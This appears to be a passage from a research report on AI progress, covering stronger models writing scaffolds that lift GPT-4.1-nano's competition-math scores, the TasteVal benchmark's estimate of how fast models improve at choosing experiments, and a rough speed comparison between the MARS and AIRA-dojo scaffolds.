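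Better models can also write better scaffolds, so a weak model can still gain a great deal from a scaffold without a human having to design it. Du and colleagues had several models improve the scaffold around GPT-4.1-nano, a small and much weaker model, for competition mathematics problems, and tested each finished scaffold on problems from other years. With a single call per problem, GPT-4.1-nano got 20.0% right. The original Qwen model's scaffold raised this only to 23.3%, while MLExpert's reached 43.7% and GLM-5.3's reached 48.1%. Extra computing explains some of the improvement, since MLExpert's scaffold made 8.4 calls per problem. But taking the most common of five answers gave only 24.8%, and an earlier version of MLExpert wrote a scaffold that reached 38.1% with 3.5 calls per problem.

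### Model gains with a fixed coding agent

Even if a scaffold's advantage stays the same, a newer model without it may soon match an older model with it. *TasteVal* (October 2026) measures how fast models improve at choosing experiments. The model under test designs each experiment and interprets the result, but the same coding agent writes and runs the code for every model, so a newer model can't score higher just by being better at programming.

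The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, each attempted by at least two of 24 human experts. A model's score measures how efficiently it uses experimental computing to match the best expert attempt, so a model that needs half as much computing as the expert scores 2. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The recent pace amounts to a 16-fold gain per year, with an interval of about 5-fold to more than 100-fold.

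The MARS scaffold won medals in 28.4% of attempts after four hours, while AIRA-dojo won them in 24.4% after 24 hours. MARS was therefore at least six times as fast, and it also cut the model cost from $39.00 to $9.60 per task. Models would take about eight months to become six times as efficient at the recent pace in *TasteVal*, or three years at the earlier pace.

This comparison is rough because the tasks differ and MARS also improves coding and debugging, which the setup with a fixed coding agent excludes. Time savings also look largest when the weaker agent has stopped improving. If AIRA-dojo had already reached most of its final score after eight hours, counting the remaining 16 hours would inflate the factor of six.
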